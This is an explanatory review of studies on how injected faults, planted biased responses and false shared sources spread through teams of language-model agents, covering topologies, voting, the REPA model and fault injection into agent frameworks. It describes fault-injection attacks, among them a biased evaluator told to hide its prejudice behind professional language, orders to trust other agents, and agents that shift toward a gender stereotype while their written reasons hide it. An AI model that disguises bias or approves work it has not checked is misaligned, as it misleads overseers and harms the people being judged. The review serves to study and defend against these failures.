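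In the fully connected team, when four agents had their first responses replaced with planted ones, those agents changed about 16.5% of their decisions in the next round and fewer in the round after. Agents that had only read the planted text changed far fewer. The team's final vote, which stars, chains and cycles don't have, then reduced the effect of the remaining changes. When four responses in a mesh were replaced in the second round, 10% of individual decisions changed but only 5% of the team's.

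Shen and colleagues had found the opposite order with GPT-3.5 in 2025. They took 500 general-knowledge questions that a team of six had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and counted how often the team's answer became wrong. They then removed links at random until the fully connected team was a chain. The score based on this count was highest for the fully connected team and up to 19% lower for the chain. This score gives less weight to agents with many links, which favours dense teams, so the unweighted gap was probably larger.

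In their fully connected team, however, the agents answer one after another, and each reads all the earlier answers before giving its own. A wrong answer from an early agent therefore reaches the later agents before they answer, as in a chain.

### Early and late in a chain

In the chain, a planted response generally changed more decisions the closer it was to the end. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, divergence rose from 17% when the researchers replaced A1's response to 30% when they replaced A4's. It rose from 19% to 40% on reoffending and from 22% to 38% on hospital readmission, but only from about 10% to 12% on income, judging by the averages.

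The 17% is an average over A2 to A5, while the 30% covers only A5. Effects usually fade from one agent to the next, so the average combines strong early effects with weaker later ones. Suppose a planted response always changes 30% of the next agent's decisions, and the effect on each further agent is 60% of the effect on the one before. After a planted response at A1, divergence would be 30%, 18%, 11% and 6%, an average of 16%, close to the measured 17%. The final decision would change in only 6% of cases, compared with 30% after a planted response at A4. The position of the planted response therefore probably affects the team's answer even more than the published figures suggest.

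Qwen3-8B's A3 changed more often after a planted A2 (32%) than its A2 did after a planted A1 (25%), which fading doesn't explain. A2 and A3 have the same instructions and read the same profile and planted text, so they should give much the same answers in the injected runs, and the difference must come mostly from the baseline runs. Decisions probably shift as they pass along an undisturbed chain, leaving A3's baseline answer further than A2's from the answer the planted text produces.

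In chains, Gemma-4-26B-A4B mostly moved away from the stereotype, so more change doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The result shows that late messages influence this model more, whichever direction the change takes.

A similar pattern appears within a single model's reasoning. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, a 2025 study of reasoning steps, inserted wrong numbers into Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on school mathematics problems. An error in the last of four steps lowered accuracy by about 52%, compared with 15% for an error in the second step. After the last step, the model has no further steps in which to correct the mistake.

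In a stricter chain, later errors were not always worse. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, had four agents solve arithmetic problems in stages, with each later agent seeing only the previous agent's output. Without a fault, their chain of Qwen3-14B agents solved 57% of the problems. With a fault at the first, second, third or fourth stage, it solved 21%, 20%, 33% and 2%. A fault at the fourth stage is bound to do the most damage because that agent writes the final answer. Among the first three stages, a fault at the third did the least damage.

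Teams that discuss in rounds can also be more vulnerable early on. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, had four evaluators score job applicants over five rounds and gave one evaluator a biased prompt for two rounds. The other evaluators picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the prompt. When the researchers tested timing with one model, bias in early rounds affected the outcome far more than the same bias in later rounds. The panel's scores moved less and less from round to round, so late bias reached evaluators whose scores had largely settled. In a chain, each agent answers only once, so it has no earlier position to keep.

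The biased evaluator also had instructions to hide its prejudice behind confident professional language, which may have helped the bias last. The open stereotype in *Corrupting Ties*, by contrast, weakened as the dense teams kept talking.

### Four kinds of response

Divergence and adoption together separate four reactions to a planted response:

- Insensitive: few decisions change. Gemma-4-26B-A4B reacted this way in fully connected teams and meshes.
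- Unstable: many decisions change, but about as many move away from the planted answer as towards it. Gemma-4-12B did this in chains and cycles.
- Adopting: many decisions change, mostly towards the planted answer. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case.
- Counteracting: many decisions change, mostly away from the planted answer. Gemma-4-26B-A4B did this in chains and cycles, so the same model can be insensitive in one topology and counteracting in another.

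Chataigner and colleagues repeated the experiment with random answers to test whether Qwen3-8B was following the stereotype or reacting to any planted text. About half the answers were True and half False, with reasons based on criminal history, education or medical history. They often changed more decisions than the biased answers did, but adoption of the gender stereotype stayed close to zero. The researchers conclude that any planted text makes the model's decisions less stable, but only biased text shifts them towards the stereotype.

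The control supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A random answer matches the stereotype about half the time, so an agent that copied every random answer would also show adoption near zero if its baseline decisions matched the stereotype about half the time. The control does rule out the possibility that planted text pushes Qwen3-8B towards the stereotype regardless of its content. But the model may still follow whatever it reads, and testing that would require measuring adoption against the random answers instead of the stereotype.

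The agents' written reasons do not reliably show why they changed their decisions. The researchers read a sample of income decisions in which Qwen3-8B had been right in the baseline run and then switched to the stereotyped answer. For women, agents now dismissed capital gains and education as insufficient, although they had relied on the same evidence before. Some wrote that gender should not affect the decision but still reversed it. Someone who looked only for open prejudice in the written reasons would have missed these cases.

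### What the agents can work out for themselves

Every agent in *Corrupting Ties* reads the full profile, so even the last agent in a chain can make its own judgment of the person. Bu and colleagues measured how much such access helps. With a fault at the first stage, their strict chain of Qwen3-14B agents solved 21% of the problems, compared with 60% when all the later agents could also read the original problem. The same access raised the fault-free score from 57% to 87%, so part of the gain was unrelated to the fault. As a share of the matching fault-free score, accuracy rose from 37% to 69%. Two other models improved by similar amounts. On a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the fault did not detectably reduce accuracy even in the strict chain.

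A chain of specialists who saw only the previous agent's work would therefore probably be affected more than the chain in *Corrupting Ties*, although Bu and colleagues note that no widely used framework imposes this restriction by default. The True-or-False format also limits how much divergence can appear. An agent that lost track of the case and guessed would still match its baseline decision about half the time, but a guess on an arithmetic problem would almost never match.

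## One faulty agent compared with a faulty source that all agents read

Every agent in *Corrupting Ties* could read the person's profile, and the profile was correct. A shared source like this helps a team recover from a faulty agent, but only if the source is correct. *From Local Errors to System Failures* planted errors either in one agent's input or in the input that all the agents share. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points on average when the error was in one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the shared input.

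### The same error in two places

The teams answered questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each question requires several connected facts. The researchers planted each error by editing the input, then compared the run containing the error with a matching baseline run. For a factual error, a language model changed a name, relation, date or quantity and left the rest of the text unchanged. For example, it might change the year a company was founded from 1921 to 1912. The agents kept their normal instructions, and nobody told them to defend the error.

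In "localized exposure", one agent receives the edited text and the others receive the original. In "common exposure", every agent that reads the shared input receives the edited text. The researchers tested factual errors, invented information, unfaithful use of sources and irrelevant material. Accuracy was lower under common exposure in every combination.

The six workflows were a chain, parallel work followed by a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a limited number of rounds, and a mesh. The agents ran on three Qwen models: Qwen2.5-14B (2024), Qwen3.5-9B (2026) and Qwen3.5-122B (2026). The ranges of 2 to 4 and 16 to 27 points span the three models' averages over the six workflows.

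With the shared error, the loss also depended heavily on the workflow. These are two results for the 14B model:

| Workflow | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with the shared error | Points lost | Share of baseline accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 38% | 8% | 30 | 79% |
| Feedback | 34% | 28% | 6 | 18% |

Both teams got most questions wrong even without an injected error. A team with a baseline of 34% can't lose more than 34 points, so a small drop in points can be a large relative loss. The 122B model had the highest baseline in every workflow but lost 21 to 33 points under common exposure. Better models have more right answers to lose, and they may follow the supplied text more faithfully.

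The agents ran at temperature 0.7, so the drops of 2 to 4 points under localized exposure could be partly natural variation between runs, but the losses from the shared error are far too large to be explained that way.

When all agents read the faulty source, more of them see the false text and none has the correct text to compare it with. The judge also counted refusals as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may come from teams that noticed a problem and declined to answer.

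### How REPA combines the agents' responses

Yu and colleagues wanted to predict how much an error would affect a team's output from measurements of its individual agents. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), works in four steps:

1. An observer, which is itself a language model, compares the paired runs. It scores the difference in each agent's input and output on the four types of error.
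2. For each agent, the researchers fit two sets of coefficients to these scores. One describes how errors in the source and in other agents' messages add up in the agent's input. The other describes how much of the input error reaches the agent's output.
3. For a new question, REPA takes only the measured error at the source. It then goes through the agents in the order in which they ran, and uses each agent's predicted output to calculate the next agent's input.
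4. The predicted error in the last agent's output is the prediction for the team.

With a single type of error, two equations are enough. For each agent v:

input error of v = b_v × source error + Σ_u r_vu × output error of u

output error of v = m_v × input error of v

Here b_v is the weight of the source in agent v's input, r_vu is the weight of agent u's message, and m_v is the share of the input error that agent v passes on. The full version replaces each of these numbers with a table, so a factual error in the input can, for example, lead to invented information in the output.

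Suppose two agents research a question separately and a final agent gives their reports equal weight. Every agent passes on 0.6 of the error in its input, and a false source contains an error of size 1. If only one researcher reads the false source, its report contains an error of 0.6 and the other report contains none. The final agent's input error is (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3, and its output error is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If both researchers read it, the input error is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6, and the output error is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

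Adding researchers reduces the error only when a single report is corrupted. With five researchers, one corrupted report produces a final error of 0.6 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.07, but five corrupted reports still produce 0.36. If the final agent also reads the false source and gives it the same weight as each of two reports, the error rises to 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.44.

For longer workflows, REPA multiplies the coefficients along each path from the source to the final output and adds the products. The calculation ends even if the workflow has a feedback loop, because each call to an agent counts as a separate step and the number of rounds is limited. But an error in an early agent's coefficient affects every later prediction that depends on that agent.

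### How well the predictions matched

The researchers compared REPA with three simpler methods that predict the final error directly from the source error, ignoring the agents in between. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured effects. A value of 1 means the predictions put the test conditions in exactly the right order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
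|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient for all errors | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| One coefficient per type of error | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Direct regression with all types combined | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

REPA was much better at ranking the conditions but only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression.

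REPA also had an important advantage in the comparison because it used separate coefficients for localized and common exposure, while direct regression used one set for both. Direct regression therefore predicted the same effect for an error of a given size whether one agent or all of them received it. Placement matters so much that a method that ignores it is bound to rank the conditions badly. Fitting a separate direct regression for each placement would have been a fairer test of whether following the error from agent to agent improves the prediction.

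For a wider test, the researchers built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions with supporting texts from ten domains. Three domains are existing tests whose questions take several facts to answer (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue). GPT-5.6 wrote the questions for the other seven, which are the Roman Empire, photosynthesis, DNA, black holes, the gene-editing method CRISPR, blockchain and machine learning. Each domain has 100 questions for fitting, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

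REPA's rank correlations across the ten domains averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with eight at 0.82 or higher. REPA predicted the sizes of the effects less reliably. Its average error was only 0.02 on DNA but 0.39 on photosynthesis, even though it ranked the photosynthesis conditions well (0.82). Predictions tended to be better in domains where the 14B model answered more questions correctly by itself. On average, that model exactly matched the reference answer on only 24% of questions, so these domains have the same low-baseline problem.

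### Locating a disabled agent

REPA's logic can also be used in reverse to trace changes throughout the team back to the agent that caused them. To test this, Yu and colleagues told the first agent in the workflow to produce an empty placeholder instead of its usual work. An observer then recorded which agents' outputs lacked real content.

For example, if the first of three agents in a chain outputs nothing, the other two might have nothing to say, and all three would score 1 for missing content. You can't tell from the scores alone where the problem began. But if earlier measurements showed that a blank message usually adds 0.9 to the next agent's score, only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 of each of the other two agents' scores is unexplained. No agent comes before the first, so its whole score of 1 is unexplained, and it must be the source.

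REPA found the disabled agent in 77% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 5%. A method that looked only at each agent's own change found it in 43% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 23%. However, a rule that always blamed the first agent would have found this fault every time. The observer also counted wrong but substantive work as present, so the test shows that REPA can locate missing work but doesn't show whether it can locate a plausible false statement.

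In a related test with the 14B model, the researchers disabled agents at different points in the six workflows, so the faults were again missing work. Each method could then restore one agent's normal instructions. Accuracy was 17% with the faults, 31% after REPA chose which agent to restore, and 32% with no agent disabled.

### A language model as the measuring instrument

All REPA's measurements depend on an observer model's judgment of how serious an error is. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the observer after comparing its scores on 200 pairs of outputs with the average scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for invented information, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the reference scores also came from language models, this comparison would miss any errors of judgment that all three models share.

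The prediction tests used an older scoring method, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with GPT and Claude doesn't validate it. In those tests, the observer was also told about the intended injection and instructed not to treat that information as evidence. An observer that expects a large error may score it higher both at the source and at the end, which would make the two scores match more closely than they should.

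A separate judge measured accuracy by comparing each final answer with a known correct one, so the accuracy losses of 2 to 4 and 16 to 27 points don't depend on these scores.

### One, two or three misinformed agents

The debates and the votes without discussion in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* show how the loss grows with the number of misinformed agents. The table gives the points of accuracy that GPT-OSS-120B lost relative to the same procedure without misinformation:

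| Agents with the false passage | Common sense, vote only | Common sense, debate | Moral judgment, vote only | Moral judgment, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.1 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
| Two | 34.4 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| Three | 43.2 | 37.2 | 56.7 | 45.6 |

When the three agents voted without discussion, one misinformed agent did almost no harm because the other two outvoted it, but the loss jumped once misinformed agents had a majority. When the agents debated, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the number of misinformed agents. On common-sense questions, it was 10.7 points with one misinformed agent and 26.2 with two, close to one third (12.4) and two thirds (24.8) of the loss with all three misinformed.

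REPA's sums suit the debates much better than the votes. Each additional corrupted message adds its own fixed amount, so the sums can't produce a sudden jump between one wrong vote and two. This may be one reason REPA ranks effects better than it predicts their size.

Correct information can help a team even when only one agent has it. On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three, depending on the model. Giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25–28% of the loss from giving it to all three. Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent and gave it retrieved documents, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 points across the three Qwen models.

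### Why redundancy needs independent errors

Extra agents protect a team if they are unlikely to be wrong about the same thing. Suppose three agents each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of questions. If all their errors come from a false source they share, they are wrong on the same questions, and the vote is still wrong on 10%.

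Most real teams are somewhere in between. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, describe such cases with a formula from reliability engineering:

probability that the vote is wrong = c + (1 − c) × V

Here c is the probability of a shared failure that affects all agents, and V is the probability that a majority fails for separate reasons. If half of each agent's failures have a shared cause, c is 0.05. In the remaining 95% of cases, each agent fails with a probability of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, which makes V about 0.8% for three agents. The vote is then wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8% of questions. The same calculation gives these error rates for other cases:

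| Share of each agent's failures with a common cause | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Half | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, no number of agents can bring the error rate below 5%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived a similar lower limit for a more general model of committees. They also estimated error correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 language models. They predicted committee losses on new items with an R² of 0.967 using these correlations, compared with 0.840 assuming independent errors.

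Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copying the last agent in a workflow does not protect against an earlier mistake that every copy receives. A reviewer that relies on the same source as the worker is similarly vulnerable to errors in it. The step that combines the answers is also a weak point, because all branches pass through it. In the example with two researchers, an error of size 1 in the final agent's input would produce a final error of 0.6, more than the 0.36 from two corrupted reports.

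### Different models can still make the same mistake

Running the agents on different models doesn't make their errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4%. No one had injected these errors, so the errors that agents make on their own may behave more like a faulty source that all agents read than like one faulty agent.

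Agents that read the same source can all make the same mistake even when the source isn't wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a case in which three models read the same evidence about a US budget bill. The correct answer was yes, but all three answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. A vote couldn't correct this because the models all agreed.

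Voting can still improve reliability when errors are partly shared. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then simulated votes among the programs. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

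In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that AI agents had written from one specification for a missile-defence problem. Over a million test inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

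Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, whose failures on 10,469 inputs account for more than half of the single-program average. Voting did little against mistakes that several programs shared, such as using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,452 failed at least once, and those failed on about 416 inputs on average. The 95th percentile fell only slightly, from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three.

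Voting worked well in a small test by Tunctürk and colleagues, in which three models read saved web pages about nine chemicals and listed the official hazard statements. The vote removed 36 of 37 individual failures, because the models' errors never overlapped. It still did no better than the best model, which made no errors in 90 runs. All three models read the same correct page. An error on that page would have reached all of them, and the vote could have corrected it only if at least two models had ignored what they read.

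### Giving agents separate sources

A team can keep a faulty source from reaching every agent by dividing its sources among them. In MADAM-RAG, a design from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), each agent receives a different retrieved document and answers the question from that document alone. A single false document therefore misleads at most one agent in the first round, and the others can contradict that agent's answer.

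Giving each agent a different document only partly prevents shared errors. Before the second round, every agent reads an aggregator's summary of the first-round answers, so a false claim that the aggregator accepts still reaches all of them. Several documents may repeat the same false report, so they are not necessarily independent sources. Splitting up the documents can also make questions like those in HotpotQA harder, because an agent with only one document may have only part of the answer.

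## Faults injected into working agent frameworks

Developers usually build teams of agents on an existing framework, software with its own rules for passing messages, repeating failed steps and checking results. These rules can stop some faults before any agent has to notice them. Three studies from 2026 injected faults into such frameworks. Simple rules handled repeated and misdirected messages well, and resending handled lost ones. Well-written messages with false or missing content were much harder to stop.

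| Study | Frameworks | Agents' models | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (February) | MetaGPT, Table-Critic, Camel | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 | 815: programs, questions about tables, online shopping | up to about 20,500 |
| *From Spark to Fire* (March) | LangChain, MetaGPT, CrewAI, LangGraph, AutoGen, Camel | not named | 60: data analysis, mathematics, general knowledge | about 9,700 |
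| Zhou and colleagues (October) | AutoGen | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | 100: online shopping, shop administration, a forum, software repair, office work | more than 29,000 |

Neither Jia and colleagues nor *From Spark to Fire* gives the total number of runs, so those two figures are calculated from the numbers of tasks, faults and repetitions.

### Repeated, misdirected and lost messages

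Jia and colleagues injected 15 types of fault in three ways:

- They changed prompts (four types). An agent got a second role that conflicted with its own, or an order to trust another agent without checking. In other runs, the user's request became vague or contradicted itself.
- They rewrote responses (eight types). The new text contained an impossible plan, a false fact, the wrong tool or the wrong values for a tool, or it left out important information. Other changes broke the format of a tool call, deleted part of an agent's memory, or compressed its context too far.
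- They rerouted messages (three types). A message went back to its sender, reached its receiver many times, or reached agents that had no use for it.

Rerouting did the least harm, and MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of the tasks it had solved without a fault. Its agents subscribe only to messages from certain roles, and its software deletes duplicates, so no agent had to interpret the extra messages. The researchers could not test these faults on Table-Critic or Camel, which have no separate component for passing messages.

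The three rerouting faults only add messages. Zhou and colleagues also made messages disappear, miss their deadline, or arrive outdated, incomplete or altered. The team failed in 80.2% of the 15,882 runs in which such a fault took effect, although it would have failed some of those tasks anyway.

The study built three workflows in AutoGen. In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a fourth agent decides. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor gives the worker its task and judges the evidence the worker returns. The "flat" workflow is the same as the chain, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. Other papers use "flat" to mean a fully connected team.

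When a fault was injected, the chain with the bypass succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the plain chain in 3.3% and the hierarchy in 3.2%. Nearly all of the advantage came from faults in the handover of evidence, because the bypass is designed to carry an intact copy of that evidence. The result therefore shows the value of a spare copy but is weak evidence about flat teams in general.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, when a single message disappeared during shop administration tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

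| Workflow | Request to the worker lost | Result from a tool or website lost | Evidence from the worker lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchy | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Chain with bypass | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

In these tasks, the worker queries the website repeatedly, so it often received another result after losing one. This happened in 82 of 110 runs of the chain and the hierarchy, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 runs where it didn't happen all failed. The worker hands over its evidence after it has finished querying, so evidence lost at the handover can't be replaced unless a copy travels by another route.

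In the forum, software repair and office tasks, the worst losses were the request and a tool's result, rather than the evidence. Runs that lost either one always failed, even with the bypass, because the workflow never fetched the information again. With the bypass, 43–100% of runs survived losing the evidence. The harm depends on whether the team can still get the same information elsewhere, which fits what Bu and colleagues found when later agents could reread the original problem.

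Delays can also slow a team down. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* tested the effect of a single one-second delay on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Runs took an average of 48 seconds longer when the delay held up a call to the language model, and 59 seconds longer when it held up a message between agents. The paper attributes this to knock-on effects in later steps. However, the medians were only 14 and 7 seconds, and a short wait doesn't change the text of any message, so ordinary variation in the length of runs may account for much of the average increases.

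### Messages that arrive with missing or false content

A failure is silent, in the definition of Zhou and colleagues, if the run continues after the fault with no immediate rejection or error signal and fails later. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share varied greatly with the type of fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete content | 76.2% |
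| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Outdated message | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence | 0% |
| Missed deadline | 0% |

A visible sign of a fault, such as a missed deadline, gives the software or its operator something to react to, but it does not prevent failure by itself. Teams failed in 73.4% of the runs with a missed deadline, compared with 85.5% of those with incomplete content.

The high figure for incomplete content is partly due to the scoring. In one forum task, a message lost three required pieces of evidence on its way to the verifier, which accepted it anyway. The team's final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete.

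The bypass gave much less protection against incomplete messages than against lost ones. In software repair tasks, 79–100% of runs succeeded when the verifier's copy of the evidence disappeared, but none did when that copy was incomplete. The deciding agent had an intact copy in both cases, so the incomplete message, or the way the scoring treated it, must have caused the failures. Altered content caused only 3.1% of these software repair runs to fail, but 99.6% of runs in online shopping.

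Over a matched set of runs, the bypass cut the failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%. The silent failure rate hardly changed, from 17.6% to 16.6%, so silent failures made up about half of the remaining failures. Nearly all of the silent failures came from incomplete or altered content.

The same contrast appears within MetaGPT. When Jia and colleagues rerouted messages, it still solved more than 93% of the tasks it had solved without faults. When they replaced true statements with plausible false ones, it solved only 23% of those tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 45% with GPT-5. An agent can delete a duplicate by comparing two messages, but it needs some knowledge of what is true to reject a false statement.

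### Resending and rechecking

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in another 1,098 runs. The first, which resends lost messages and ignores duplicates, raised the success rate from 0% to 100% for both faults but did little against faulty evidence.

The second protection checks whether the evidence meets the task's requirements and fetches it again if it is incomplete or inconsistent. Success rose from 55.6% to 100% when the evidence was incomplete, and from 50.0% to 100% when the fault had changed an identity in it. Of 106 failures without protection, resending would have prevented 67.9% and checking the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

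Fetching the evidence again only works if the fault doesn't affect the new delivery too. The researchers tested this by corrupting more and more of the deliveries. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without and with both protections:

| Deliveries with the fault | Chain | Chain with bypass |
|---|---|---|
| First handover only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handover and every new delivery | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
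| All routes, including the bypass | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The last row resembles a false source that all agents read, where extra copies don't help either.

A correct result can also hide errors along the way. In a separate test, the chain with the bypass completed every task that had faulty evidence, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had wrongly accepted the evidence. The check removed these mistakes without changing the success rate. However, it requires a list of what the evidence should contain, which open-ended tasks rarely come with.

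### Four tiers of fault tolerance

Jia and colleagues read the logs of their runs and sorted whatever had stopped a fault into four tiers:

- Mechanism: the design of the system, such as a review loop, a vote, or an automatic retry. For most faulty tool calls, a failed call produced an error message and the system tried again. These mechanisms reacted in at least 85% of cases, and whenever they reacted, they repaired the call.
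- Rule: fixed program logic, such as deleting duplicates. In MetaGPT, rules caught and repaired every rerouted message and every overlong context.
- Prompt: the instructions that define an agent's role. The results ranged from no recovery at all to 91%, depending on the fault and the system.
- Reasoning: the model's own ability to notice that something is wrong. This was the main defence against false facts, contradictory requests and vague requests, because such text passes every check of format.

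Systems can repair a fault and still fail the task. For tool faults, the final success rate was sometimes as low as 61%, even though the systems had repaired every fault they reacted to.

The published reaction rates are misleading for the prompt and reasoning tiers, where they are always 100%. The rate is defined as the share of tasks in which a system detects something abnormal and responds. But MetaGPT and Camel have a rate of 100% when an agent is ordered to trust another agent, even though neither system recovered on a single task with this fault. Here the rate evidently reflects the change to the prompt, not an agent noticing it.

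### Linear designs and feedback loops

Table-Critic answers questions about tables. One agent proposes an answer with its reasoning, and a judge checks it. If the judge finds a mistake, other agents criticise and revise the answer, and the cycle can repeat. In MetaGPT's fixed sequence, a later agent does not normally send work back. The table gives the percentage of previously solved tasks that each system still solved, with a range where the two models differed:

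| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible plan | 44–56 | above 89 |
| Conflicting role | 24–32 | 79–91 |
| Contradictory or vague request | at most 14 | 17–41 |
| Order to trust another agent | 0 | 6–71 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that feedback loops neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. The figure seems to come from the gap of about 45 points in the first row, which is a difference in the share of tasks solved under one fault, not a share of faults.

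The loop is a plausible reason for the gap, because a judge that sees a bad plan can have it redone. But the tasks also differ: Table-Critic can go back to the table whenever an answer looks wrong, while MetaGPT has to write a program that passes hidden tests. The comparison is especially unfair for vague requests. If "sort by revenue descending" becomes "organize the data appropriately", reviewing can't recover the missing detail, which the tests still check for.

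A better comparison would add a loop to a linear team and change nothing else. Huang and colleagues came close when they let Self-collaboration's agents challenge messages and added an inspector. These changes brought its score almost back to normal.

MetaGPT is also not strictly linear, despite the label, because its agents share a pool of earlier messages and can look up what the previous agent left out. When the researchers removed important information, MetaGPT still solved over 90% of the tasks it had solved before. Camel, whose two agents have only their conversation to draw on, still solved about 67%.

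### When a stronger model does worse

When no fault was injected, GPT-5 solved more tasks than DeepSeek-V3 in all three systems. In MetaGPT, it was also better at handling false facts (45% against 23%) and impossible plans (56% against 44%), because it compared what it received with the original task.

Table-Critic gave the opposite result when Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally and also inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the team still solved only 6.32% of the tasks it had solved without the faults, compared with 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's judge followed the order and approved the wrong reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3's judge often ignored the order and challenged the answer.

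They report that GPT-5's judge did this in about 93.68% of the failed cases. That number is exactly 100 − 6.32, so it is probably the share of all tasks that failed.

The conflicting role had a similar but smaller effect in Table-Critic, with 79% for GPT-5 and 91% for DeepSeek-V3. Huang and colleagues' faulty GPT-4o agents were similarly obedient. Obedience is a weakness when the instructions are faulty, but that is no reason to prefer weaker models in general, since an agent that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one.

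When messages were lost or damaged, the choice of model made little difference. Zhou and colleagues recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs by changing the model, compared with 19% to 27% by changing the workflow to the chain with the bypass.

### How one false statement spreads

*From Spark to Fire* follows a single false statement as agents cite and restate it. An agent counts as adopting the statement if it repeats the statement as true or bases its work on it. Mentioning the statement only to reject it does not count.

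The propagation model resembles models of infectious disease. For agent i, s_i(t) is the probability that it has adopted the statement by round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

- β (beta) is the probability that one message with the false statement persuades its reader.
- δ (delta) is the probability that an agent drops the statement again.
- Π_j is a product over all agents j whose messages agent i receives.

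The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one message persuades the agent. Suppose β is 0.4, and an agent that hasn't adopted the statement reads messages from two others. One has certainly adopted it, and the other has adopted it with probability 0.5. The probability that neither persuades the agent is (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the agent adopts the statement with probability 0.52.

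In this equation, a correct neighbour has no effect because it multiplies the product by 1, so adding links can only spread the error. In the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, correct neighbours move an agent's opinion back towards the truth.

From their equation, the researchers derive a condition for early growth, βρ > δ, where ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix, or its largest absolute eigenvalue. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a fully connected team and 2 in a star. In a one-way chain it is 0, because no message returns to an earlier agent. According to the condition, an error could never grow in a chain, yet in the experiment it reached 92% of the agents. An error can spread through a chain without multiplying, because it only has to pass down each link once. The paper describes the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

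The model's predicted curves closely matched the observed ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers fitted β and δ to only four points per curve, each an average of 20 trials. They also tracked a meaningless codeword, so the test measured copying rather than belief. β should describe the agents rather than the network, but its fitted value fell from 0.92 in the chain to 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the fully connected team.

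### Chains, stars and fully connected teams

In the main test of spread, the researchers put an outdated notice about a data source's move into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted it in every run. In LangChain, which arranged its agents in a chain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. The notice spread this widely even though several of the teams included a reviewer.

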